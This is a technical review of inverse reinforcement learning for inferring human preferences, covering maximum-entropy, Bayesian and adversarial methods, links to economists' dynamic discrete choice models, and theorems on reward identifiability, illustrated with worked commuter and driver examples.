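# Inverse reinforcement learning applied to human and social behaviour: what has been studied and how far the results can be trusted

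## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating what a decision maker wants from a record of its behaviour. An early application, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The researchers fitted these records to a road map that listed the type, speed and number of lanes of every road segment. They then searched for a set of penalties, one for each kind of road and each kind of turn, that would make the recorded routes look like reasonable choices, and used those penalties to predict trips they had left out of the fitting.

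In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a reward that someone has specified in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) traces the problem to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the first algorithms to a paper he wrote with Andrew Ng two years later.

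### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts. The states are the situations a decision maker can be in, such as the road segment a taxi is on. The actions are what the decision maker can do there, such as the turns open at the next junction. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the present state and action ("Markov" means that nothing earlier matters). They are trivial on a road map, where a left turn always leads to the road on the left, but much harder to estimate for a doctor choosing a drug. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ a number that represents how much the decision maker wants it. The discount factor $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future,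 so with $\beta = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its size.

A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that a decision maker takes each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, here one taxi trip. The researcher has a set of trajectories and, usually, some knowledge of the transition probabilities, but does not know the reward function.

To make the search manageable, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state or action:

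$$r(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \theta_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K f_K(s,a).$$

Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of these features, so they only had to infer the weights $\theta$. Because the researcher picks the features, the model can't represent a motive they leave out, such as a driver avoiding a street because of a bad memory. Later work such as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can combine raw measurements in ways nobody specified but is somewhat harder to interpret.

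One more quantity is needed, the value of an action. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of everything expected to follow:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the transition probability and $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next state $s'$. A turn onto a slow street can have a low reward and a high value if the street leads to a motorway.

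*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two reasons for inferring the reward function rather than just describing the behaviour. The first is that reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and testing such a model requires knowing what reward the person or animal is pursuing. The second is that some goals are hard to write down, and a machine could learn them from a demonstration instead. The entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* points out that engineers often spend considerable effort adjusting a hand-written reward until the best policy under it performs the task they had in mind.

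Reproducing behaviour and identifying the reward behind it require different standards of success. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert it learned from, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it might never recover that reward. This can be enough for an engineer, but someone studying taxi drivers or patients is trying to learn the reward function itself, so an incorrect one is a failure even if it produces the right behaviour.

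### Softmax choice

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. The simplest is perfect optimisation, in which the decision maker always takes the action with the highest value. This model leaves no room for mistakes, so a single trip by the slower road rules out every reward function under which the faster road is better. Ziebart and colleagues observed that when behaviour is imperfect or the features leave something out, often no reward function makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

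Most of the studies in this field therefore use softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur. The formula follows from a modest assumption. Suppose the odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ depend only on how far apart their values are, so that the odds are $g(Q_a - Q_b)$ for some increasing function $g$. Odds multiply: the odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$. So $g(x+y) = g(x)\,g(y)$, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. Writing $g(x) = e^{x/\sigma}$ gives

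$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how noisy the choices are. When $\sigma$ is near zero, the agent almost always chooses the best action, and when it is very large, all actions become equally likely.

A commuter takes a 20-minute route to work on 80% of mornings and a 25-minute route on the other 20%. This example assumes that travel time is the only feature, that each minute reduces her reward by $c$ units, and that $\sigma = 1$. She chooses once each morning and no further decision follows, so the value of each route is its reward, $-20c$ or $-25c$. Under softmax choice, the odds of her taking the faster route are $e^{5c}$. The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so $5c = \ln 4$ and each minute reduces her reward by $\ln(4)/5$, or about 0.277 units.

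An estimated weight mixes how much a person cares about something with how consistently she acts on it. A second commuter who dislikes travel time just as much as the first but chooses half as noisily would take the fast route on 94% of mornings, and the same calculation would give her a weight of 0.555 per minute, twice the first commuter's. Ratios between weights avoid this problem because the noise cancels. If one route also had a toll, dividing the weight on minutes by the weight on money would give a price for a minute.

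### Maximum-entropy IRL

A reward can be worked out by hand when there is only one feature and one choice. The taxi study had 22 features and hundreds of thousands of road segments, too many to work through by hand, and it introduced what has become the standard procedure.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning builds on a result from Abbeel and Ng. Each feature is added up along each recorded trajectory and averaged across trajectories, which gives, for example, the average miles of motorway and number of left turns per trip. If a model's trips have the same expected feature totals as the real ones, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, then the model's trips earn the same average reward as the real ones, whatever the weights are. Many different mixtures of routes can have the same totals, so Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum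 entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so maximising it avoids favouring any route more than the totals require. The resulting distribution is softmax choice applied to whole routes, with each path $\zeta$ given a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$, where $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights and $f_\zeta$ is the path's feature totals.

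Finding the weights is then a loop:

1. Guess the weights $\theta$.
2. Solve for the policy. A backward pass starts at the destination and works outward, adding up at every junction the exponentiated rewards of all the routes that lead on from there. The probability of a turn is the share of that sum belonging to routes that begin with it.
3. Work out the expected feature totals. A forward pass starts at the origin, spreads imaginary trips through the network according to the policy, and counts how often they use each segment.
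4. Compare these with the observed totals and adjust each weight by a small multiple of the gap, observed minus expected. Then return to step 2.

For the commuter, the observed total is an average of 21 minutes a morning. The calculation starts with a weight of zero on minutes. The model then predicts that the commuter takes each route half the time, for an average of 22.5 minutes, 1.5 too many. With a step size of 0.1, the weight drops to −0.15, the fast route's share rises to 68% and the average falls to 21.6. The next step takes the weight to −0.21 and the average to 21.3. The steps shrink as the predicted average approaches the observed one, and the weight settles at −0.277, the answer already found by hand.

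The gap in step 4 is also the slope of the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded trips. The loop is therefore ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation, and when transitions are certain, as on a road map, the likelihood has no false peaks where the loop could get stuck. The original 2008 method handled uncertain transitions poorly because it relied on an approximation that holds only if chance has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it counted the randomness of the world along with the randomness of the choices, which biased it towards risk-seeking. Ziebart and other colleagues fixed this in 2010 with "causal" entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices. The fix matters little for taxis but a good deal for medicine or finance. The method still takes a lot of computation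 because step 2 solves an entire decision problem on every pass, and in the classic version this step needs known transition probabilities and a list of every state.

### Bayesian and adversarial IRL

Maximum-entropy estimation produces a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour seldom contains enough information to justify one answer, and computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead. Their method starts from a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is before seeing the behaviour. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the recorded actions, in which each action contributes a factor proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action if all later choices are perfect, and $\alpha$ expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. The product,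 rescaled, is the posterior. Because no computer can list every reward function, the algorithm samples them by taking a random walk among them. The posterior shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the commuter's 80% came from eight mornings out of ten, a flat prior leaves a 95% range for the penalty per minute of about 0.01 to 0.7. Eight hundred mornings out of a thousand narrow it to between 0.25 and 0.31. The prior also makes assumptions explicit. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given a fully specified optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero in most states, an assumption that a user of the algorithm could easily make without knowing it.

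Adversarial IRL handles problems too large to solve afresh at every iteration. It alternates between training a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a given state and action came from the human record or from the policy. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. This requires only samples of behaviour, not a formula for the transition probabilities. Ho and Ermon published the first prominent version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. It copies behaviour well but gives a poor reward function, because the discriminator's score depends on the environment in which training took place. To address this, Fu and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that is itself named adversarial IRL (AIRL). It splits the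 score into $g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s)$, so that $h$ can absorb the environment's effects and leave the reward in $g$. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with GAIL failed completely after two of its legs were disabled, whereas the reward from AIRL let it learn to crawl. The proof that AIRL recovers the reward covers only cases where transitions are certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Most human choices fall outside these cases because prices and effort depend on the action taken.

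### The link with dynamic discrete choice

Economists had derived the softmax formula for sequential choices two decades before the taxi study, but in a different way. Their method, dynamic discrete choice, estimates preferences from such choices. Rust founded much of it in 1987 by extending McFadden's earlier model of one-off decisions. In this model, the commuter always takes the route that is best that morning. Her choices look random only because each route's reward has an extra component, $\varepsilon(a)$, that she knows and the researcher does not. It might reflect an errand or a traffic report on the radio.

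Suppose these hidden components are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Action $k$ wins if its total value, $x$, exceeds all the others. Multiplying the density of $x$ by the chance that every rival falls below it, and adding up over all $x$, gives

$$P(k) = \int e^{-(x-Q_k)} \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{Q_i}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{Q_k}}{\sum_i e^{Q_i}}.$$

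In the maximum-entropy account, the decision maker picks a probability $q_a$ for each action to maximise the average value plus an entropy bonus, $\sum_a q_a Q_a - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$. At the maximum, $Q_a - \log q_a$ is the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q_a}$. This is the same formula as before, but this account has no hidden component.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the agreement extends to whole sequences of decisions. In both models the value of a state is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, provided the hidden components average zero and the entropy bonus has a matching scale. Given the same reward function and discount factor, the models therefore produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them.

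The two models still differ in what they assume a person is doing. In one, the commuter has a taste for randomness, while in the other she has motives that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust, writing from the economists' side, find it unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible interpretation, from Matejka and McKay, in which the entropy term represents the cost of gathering information before choosing. That argument covers a single decision and would need considerable work to cover a sequence of decisions.

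Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood suggests another reading, in which departures from the best action are errors. For one choice between two routes it gives the same 80% and 20%, so the commuter's choices cannot settle which reading is right, but the reading affects what the estimate implies for her welfare. Suppose the city closes the slow route. If her slow mornings were mistakes, the closure helps her, because her average journey falls from 21 minutes to 20. If she had reasons for them, the closure harms her, because the value of having both routes exceeds the value of the fast one alone by $\ln(1.25)$, or 0.223 units of reward. Losing the choice is then as bad for her as about 0.8 minutes of extra travel a day (and the entropy reading gives the same loss).

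### Copying behaviour without a reward

Imitation learning copies a policy from recorded behaviour without inferring a reward function, usually by training a classifier to predict the action from the state. In the commuter example, the result is a policy that takes the first route 80% of the time.

Copying behaviour directly may be enough as long as nothing changes. Adams and colleagues report comparisons by Piot and others, who found that when the reward was complicated and the environment stable, estimating a reward mostly added error, and direct copying did better. IRL did better when the reward was simple, and clearly better when the experimenters changed the transition probabilities.

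Suppose, for example, that roadworks lengthen the commuter's 20-minute route to 30 minutes. The copied policy still has her taking it on 80% of mornings. Under the inferred reward, the route is now five minutes slower than the alternative instead of five minutes faster, so the predicted share falls to 20%. This forecast is only as good as the assumption that she cares about travel time. She may take the route because it passes a bakery, in which case she would keep taking it despite a considerable delay. Both explanations fit her past choices equally well, and in general many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

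### Five tests of an inferred reward

Researchers never observe people's rewards directly, so they need other evidence for their estimates. Five kinds are available, and some are much stronger than others.

*Fit* is agreement between the model and the behaviour used to estimate it. A poor fit means that the features or the behavioural model cannot account for what people did, but a good fit shows very little. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of how often people choose it. Softmax choice then reproduces any behaviour perfectly without giving any insight into people's motives.

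*Held-out prediction* tests the fitted model on behaviour from the same setting that was not used to fit it. This guards against mistaking noise for preference. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from origin and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, and 53.0% of trips matched for at least nine-tenths of their length. Rawat and Rust overstate this result when they describe it as predicting nearly 80% of paths. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43.1%, so the learned reward function captured something beyond speed. However, the rival IRL models in the same comparison came within four percentage points on shared distance, with different estimates of what drivers want. Because held-out prediction tests the policy, reward functions that imply the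 same policy get the same score, and an imitation learner with no reward function can also do well.

*Recovery of a known reward* tests a method on a decision maker whose reward the researcher already knows, most often a simulated one. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of agent, one that had not quite finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparing reward values directly can mislead, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and that a policy wrong in a single state can be disastrous if that state is crucial. They recommend comparing how much true reward the learned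 policy and the real policy earn. This is a sound measure of performance, but it again evaluates the policy rather than the inferred reward. Recovering a known reward shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold or nearly hold. The result applies to people only so far as they decide the way the simulated agents did, and people are not softmax choosers.

*Agreement with an independent measure* means that the inferred reward matches evidence that does not come from the same choices. One could ask the commuter what she would pay to save ten minutes, or whether she likes the bakery. A match would be unlikely if the estimate were an artefact of the model. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because people can misreport their own motives and the independent measure may be wrong.

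A *transfer test* checks whether the inferred reward predicts behaviour after the environment has changed. A reward function should outperform a copied policy on this test, and wrong reward functions that passed the earlier tests can make different predictions from right ones. The roadworks would be such a test, because a reward based on minutes predicts that the commuter switches routes, while one based on the bakery predicts that she mostly stays. The test only helps if the competing explanations predict different responses to the change. If both routes became five minutes longer, the difference between them would still be five minutes and every account of her motives would still predict 80%, so a correct forecast would not help the researcher decide which account is true.

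## Theorems on how far behaviour determines the reward

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data on behaviour would single it out. Another ten years of records would not show whether the commuter takes the fast route for its speed or for its bakery. The theorems on identifiability assume that the person decides by softmax choice, that the researcher knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and that the record is long enough to give the exact policy. Real people may decide in some other way, which makes it harder to separate what they want from how they choose. The ambiguity grows when other people's choices also affect the outcome.

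*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects identifiability to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that decision rules estimated under one government policy predict behaviour poorly under another, because people adjust their decisions when the policy changes. Forecasting how they will adjust requires knowing the rewards they actually face.

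### Scale and overlapping features

As with the two commuters, choices determine only the ratio of reward to noise. Researchers usually set the noise $\sigma$ to 1, as in the examples below. Adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour if the process never ends, but if a trip can end, adding a positive constant makes longer trips more attractive.

Features that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose the commuter's slow route takes five more minutes and burns half a litre more fuel. Her 80/20 split then tells us only that five times her penalty per minute plus half her penalty per litre equals $\ln 4$. Her penalty could be 0.277 per minute and zero for fuel, or 2.77 per litre and zero for time.

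*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the general rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Two sets of weights produce the same trajectories exactly when the difference between them lies along a direction in which the likelihood is flat. These flat directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher could work them out from the road map and the list of features before recording any trips. More data reduce the error only in the other directions, where the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trajectories. The commuter's two penalties could be estimated separately only if she could also choose a slow but economical route.

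### Potential shaping

Behaviour also leaves open when a reward arrives. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[h(s')] - h(s),$$

where $E$ averages over the possible next states. This change is called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, and it leaves the policy exactly as it was.

On each step, shaping adds $\beta h(s')$ to the reward for the state the decision maker is about to enter and subtracts $h(s)$ for the state she is in. One step later she is in $s'$, so $h(s')$ is subtracted. Discounted by $\beta$, this cancels the earlier addition. Only the subtraction of $h(s)$ for her starting state remains, and her actions can't affect it. Kang gives the matching proof for softmax choice: shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same $h(s)$, which leaves choices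 unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between values.

A driver moves between two places, A and B, and discounts future rewards by a factor of $\beta = 0.9$ per step. At A, staying gives a reward of 0 and driving to B gives −0.5. At B, staying gives 1 and returning to A gives 0. Staying at B forever has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so driving there from A and staying has a value of $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.5$. The best policy is therefore to drive to B and stay.

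Now let $h(A) = 0$ and $h(B) = 2$. Staying at A still has reward 0, but driving to B has reward $-0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3$, staying at B has reward $1 + 1.8 - 2 = 0.8$, and returning has reward −2. Staying at B for ever has value 8, and driving there from A has value $1.3 + 7.2 = 8.5$. Under both reward functions, setting off from A at once is better than waiting a step by 0.85, and staying at B is better than returning by 2.35. But the driver's apparent motives differ. Under the original rewards she puts up with the drive to be at B, whereas under the new rewards she enjoys the drive itself.

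Under softmax choice, shaping is the only ambiguity left once the noise is fixed. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues prove it in IRL terms by showing that for any policy and any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces both. They also point out that with $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves $n$ numbers free, one value of $h$ for each state. In the driver's case, there are four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities.

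The driver's record would reveal less about her reward if she always chose the better option. It would show that she prefers driving to staying, but not by how much. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a softmax policy determines how the true reward ranks all possible policies in that environment, while an optimal policy generally determines only which policies are best. Occasional suboptimal choices therefore help the researcher infer the reward, provided that the softmax model describes them correctly.

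### The closed road

Suppose the road out of A closes, so that anyone who sets off for B ends up back at A. Under the true reward, driving now gives −0.5 and achieves nothing, so the driver should stay at A. Under the shaped reward, driving still gives 1.3 and staying gives 0, so the best policy is to keep driving at the closed road for ever. The 1.3 includes a bonus of 1.8 for arriving at B. The driver now receives this bonus at every attempt but never reaches B, where lower rewards would offset it.

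Both forecasts depend on what the reward is assigned to. If it can depend on where the driver ends up as well as on what she does, her record doesn't determine the reward for setting off for B and finishing at A, because it contains no such case. Skalse and Abate allow for such rewards and distinguish two kinds of freedom in the reward. One is potential shaping. The other is redistributing reward among the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same under the original transition probabilities.

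Moving reward around in this way can alone make forecasts wrong when the transition probabilities change, and shaping can alone make them wrong when the discount factor changes. For example, an impatient driver with $\beta = 0.3$ would stay at A under the true reward, because $-0.5 + 0.3/0.7$ is negative, but would set off under the shaped reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, removes the guarantee that an equivalent reward will lead to good decisions. On their scale for comparing reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, two functions at distance 0 in the old environment can be at distance 1 in the new one. An extreme $h$ produces this even when the change is tiny. With $h(B) = -1000$, the four rewards become 0, −900.5, 101 and 1000, and the driver's behaviour is still the same. If one drive in a hundred now fails and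 leaves her at A, driving is still clearly best under the true reward, but under these rewards she should stay at A.

Few researchers would publish an estimate like that, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would rule it out. The error that shaping introduces into a forecast grows with the change in transition probabilities multiplied by the differences in $h$. With $h(B) = 2$, the same one-in-a-hundred failure is equivalent to adding 0.018 to the reward for driving, which hardly matters. The theorems describe the worst member of a large family of rewards, so they show that a good fit cannot guarantee a good forecast, but not how bad a typical forecast would be.

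### The log π estimator

The reward function $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$ fits any behaviour $\pi$ perfectly because it gives every state a value of zero. The value of each action is then $\log \pi(a|s)$, so softmax choice reproduces $\pi(a|s)$. The value of each state is $\log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$, as required.

Rawat and Rust point out that this estimate is a shaped version of the true reward, with $h$ equal to the true value of each state. The immediate reward for heading to B already includes all the future reward the driver expects there, so she appears to have no interest in the future.

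The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the reward $\log \pi$ predicts the same behaviour after any change to them, as a copied policy would. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove formally that fitting rewards of this kind by IRL is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood.

The table compares the three reward functions for a driver who follows softmax choice. All three give the same behaviour at B as well.

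| Reward function | Stay at A | Drive to B | Stay at B | Return to A | Share driving from A, road open | Share driving from A, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 63% | 38% |
| Shaped, $h(B)=2$ | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −2 | 63% | 79% |
| $\log \pi$ | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.12 | −2.17 | 63% | 63% |

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually supply the $n$ missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, called the normalising or anchor action. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model includes the replacement cost. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers who give up on a story are assigned a reward of zero from then on.

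Kang sets out the calculation. Suppose the researcher knows that staying at A pays 0 and that returning from B pays 0. Under softmax choice, the value of a state equals the value of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. For staying at A this gives

$$V(A) = 0.9\,V(A) - \log 0.366,$$

so $V(A)$ is about 10.05. The same equation for returning from B, which the driver does 11.4% of the time, gives $V(B) = 0.9\,V(A) - \log 0.114$, or about 11.21. The reward for driving to B is then the logarithm of its probability, plus $V(A)$, minus $0.9\,V(B)$, which comes to −0.5. The reward for staying at B comes to 1 by the same route.

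Suppose the researcher instead assumes that staying has zero reward in either place, which sounds just as natural. The same steps give a reward of 8.5 for driving to B and −10 for returning. The model fits the driver's behaviour as well as before, but it predicts that she will drive at the closed road more than 99.9% of the time.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences a model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that any behaviour can be explained by some reward function that satisfies the anchor, so the assumption does not worsen the fit. For the same reason, researchers cannot detect a wrong anchor with any amount of data from the same environment. A researcher who wants to forecast behaviour in a changed environment has to justify the anchor from outside knowledge. A reward of zero is easier to defend for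 someone who has left the market than for someone who is sitting at home.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Another option is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone. Shaping usually violates this assumption, because the term it adds depends on where each action leads. Kang shows that the only shaping still possible uses a function $h$ whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action. If the available actions lead to sufficiently different places, $h$ must be constant, and the reward is unique up to a constant. Adversarial IRL's guarantee relies on this restriction, and Kang shows that it also requires training to converge exactly and the possible moves to link all the states.

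Unlike an anchor, this assumption can be tested against behaviour. If the driver cared only about where she was, the odds of heading for B rather than A would be the same from both places. But they are 1.7 to 1 at A and 7.8 to 1 at B, so no reward that depends on states alone fits her behaviour, because such a reward cannot include the cost of driving.

Most applied studies use a parametric form, in which a few weights determine the whole reward function. Rawat and Rust note that this can identify the reward if there are fewer weights than independent choice probabilities, although overlapping features can still prevent this. However, the form may be wrong. Suppose a researcher assumes that driving carries the same penalty in either direction and that being at B gives a fixed reward per step. This is false, because driving back to A forfeits the reward for staying at B but carries no further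 penalty. The model still fits the driver's behaviour exactly, with a penalty of 0.75 per drive and a reward of 1.03 per step at B, and it predicts that she will drive at the closed road 32% of the time.

That is close to the true 38% and much better than the forecast from the wrong anchor, because the assumed form was close to the truth. With more states than weights, a bad form would usually fit the data poorly. But a good fit doesn't show that the form is right, since other forms may fit equally well and give different forecasts.

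### Observing a second environment

A researcher can avoid adding assumptions about the reward by observing the same person, or people with the same reward, under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that these observations identify the reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ sufficiently, or if the discount factors differ and the transitions meet a further requirement.

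The closed road is such a case, because both actions lead back to A. The future is the same either way, so the driver's choices depend only on immediate rewards. She drives 38% of the time, so the log odds of driving are −0.5, which is the true difference in immediate reward between driving and staying. The researcher can then return to her behaviour on the open road, attribute the rest of the appeal of driving to what comes afterwards, and work out the remaining rewards.

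Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the unknown values of the states in the two environments, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the averages over next states. With the same discount factor in both, the true reward satisfies

$$\log \pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \beta E_1[V_1(s')] = \log \pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \beta E_2[V_2(s')]$$

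for every state and action, because both sides equal $r(s,a)$. These are linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, since adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank $2n-1$, that is, when $2n-1$ of them are independent.

The test can fail even after a large change. Suppose the driver can also visit and stay at a third place, C. Closing the road from A to B requires $h(A)$ and $h(B)$ to be equal but does not constrain $h(C)$, because trips to and from C work as before. A forecast about a new road to C could still be wrong. The changes have to reach, directly or through one another, every part of the environment that a later forecast will involve.

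Some ambiguities remain however many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable that evolves regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. If the driver prefers B more strongly in the rain, her choices will show it. But a bonus that she receives on every sunny day, whatever she does, never affects her choices, so behaviour cannot reveal it. This holds even if the weather follows a different pattern in each environment.

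The method also assumes that the reward stayed the same between environments and that the driver knows how each one works. If she has not heard about the closure, or has come to dislike the whole road, the equations give the wrong explanation for the difference in her behaviour. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so a test based on estimated transition probabilities can mislead. They give a separate condition for that case.

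### Forecasts that survive the ambiguity

Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), cited by Rawat and Rust, showed that some counterfactual predictions are the same under every equivalent reward, and described their results as "a call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

Suppose, for example, that a toll lowers the reward for driving to B by 1 and leaves the roads as they were. The true reward for driving becomes −1.5 and the shaped reward becomes 0.3. They still differ by 1.8, and this difference still cancels because the transition probabilities have not changed. Both reward functions therefore predict that the share of drives from A will fall from 63% to 58%. Using $\log \pi$ as the reward and subtracting the toll also gives the right answer, although $\log \pi$ fails completely at the closed road.

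This works for any known addition to the rewards that does not change the transition probabilities or the discount factor. In practice, the difficulty is knowing the size of the addition in units of reward. Converting a toll in dollars into those units requires a weight on money, which the researcher can estimate only if prices varied in the original data or if there is outside evidence. Forecasts can also remain correct in some cases when the transition probabilities change. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward that fits two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third, even though the reward itself is not unique.

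### What each use requires

Predicting behaviour in the same setting requires the least knowledge of the reward. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity "unproblematic" in this case, as long as people follow softmax choice and the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Any equivalent reward is enough for these predictions, and so is a copy of the policy.

If everyone faces the same environment and the researcher applies the same normalisation to all of them, people who behave alike get the same reward. Grouping people by their inferred rewards is then a sound way to describe their behaviour. Comparing ratios of weights is still safer, because the noise level cancels out. But the labels that researchers attach to the groups, such as "enjoys driving", depend on the normalisation.

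People in different environments cannot be compared in this way. Suppose two drivers have identical tastes, but one has an open road and the other a closed one. If staying is assumed to have zero reward everywhere for both, the estimated reward for setting off is 8.5 for the first driver and −0.5 for the second. A classification based on these estimates would separate the drivers despite their identical tastes.

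To forecast behaviour in a changed setting, a researcher needs to know $h$ only where the change alters what actions lead to, which is less than the whole reward function. For the closed road, the difference between $h(A)$ and $h(B)$ is enough, and a credible anchor or an earlier closure could supply it. Observation is needed to show whether such forecasts hold up after a real change.

Judging welfare requires more, because it can depend on parts of the reward that never affect a choice. For a driver who always takes the best action, being at B is worth 1.5 more than being at A under the true reward, but 0.5 less under the shaped one. If she is at A, the closure leaves her 8.5 worse off under the true reward but 4.5 better off under the shaped one, because she can now collect the advance for ever. The toll leaves her 1 worse off under both reward functions if she starts at A. Her choices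 don't show how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake, so a reward function that predicted every trip correctly could still fail to show whether a sunnier climate would make her better off.

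## Wrong assumptions about how people decide

The theorems in the previous section assume softmax choice, but people also procrastinate, misjudge risks and act on false beliefs. A researcher who doesn't know how a person decides has to infer both that and what the person wants from the same record of behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent how a person turns wants into actions as a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. Perfect optimisation and softmax choice are both planners, and a planner can also include biases, such as putting off unpleasant tasks. The researcher sees only the policy $\pi$, and every pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$ explains it.

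Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because a planner could return the observed policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function $R$ is. Suppose a commuter takes the fast route every morning. She may want to arrive early and choose well, she may want nothing in particular and take the route out of habit, or she may hate arriving early and always pick the option she likes least.

This last explanation generalises. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats a reward function the way $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so a perfect maximiser of $R$ behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of $-R$. Observing a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but not this one. When roadworks make the fast route slow, a commuter who minimises the opposite of her reward switches routes just as one who maximises her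 reward does.

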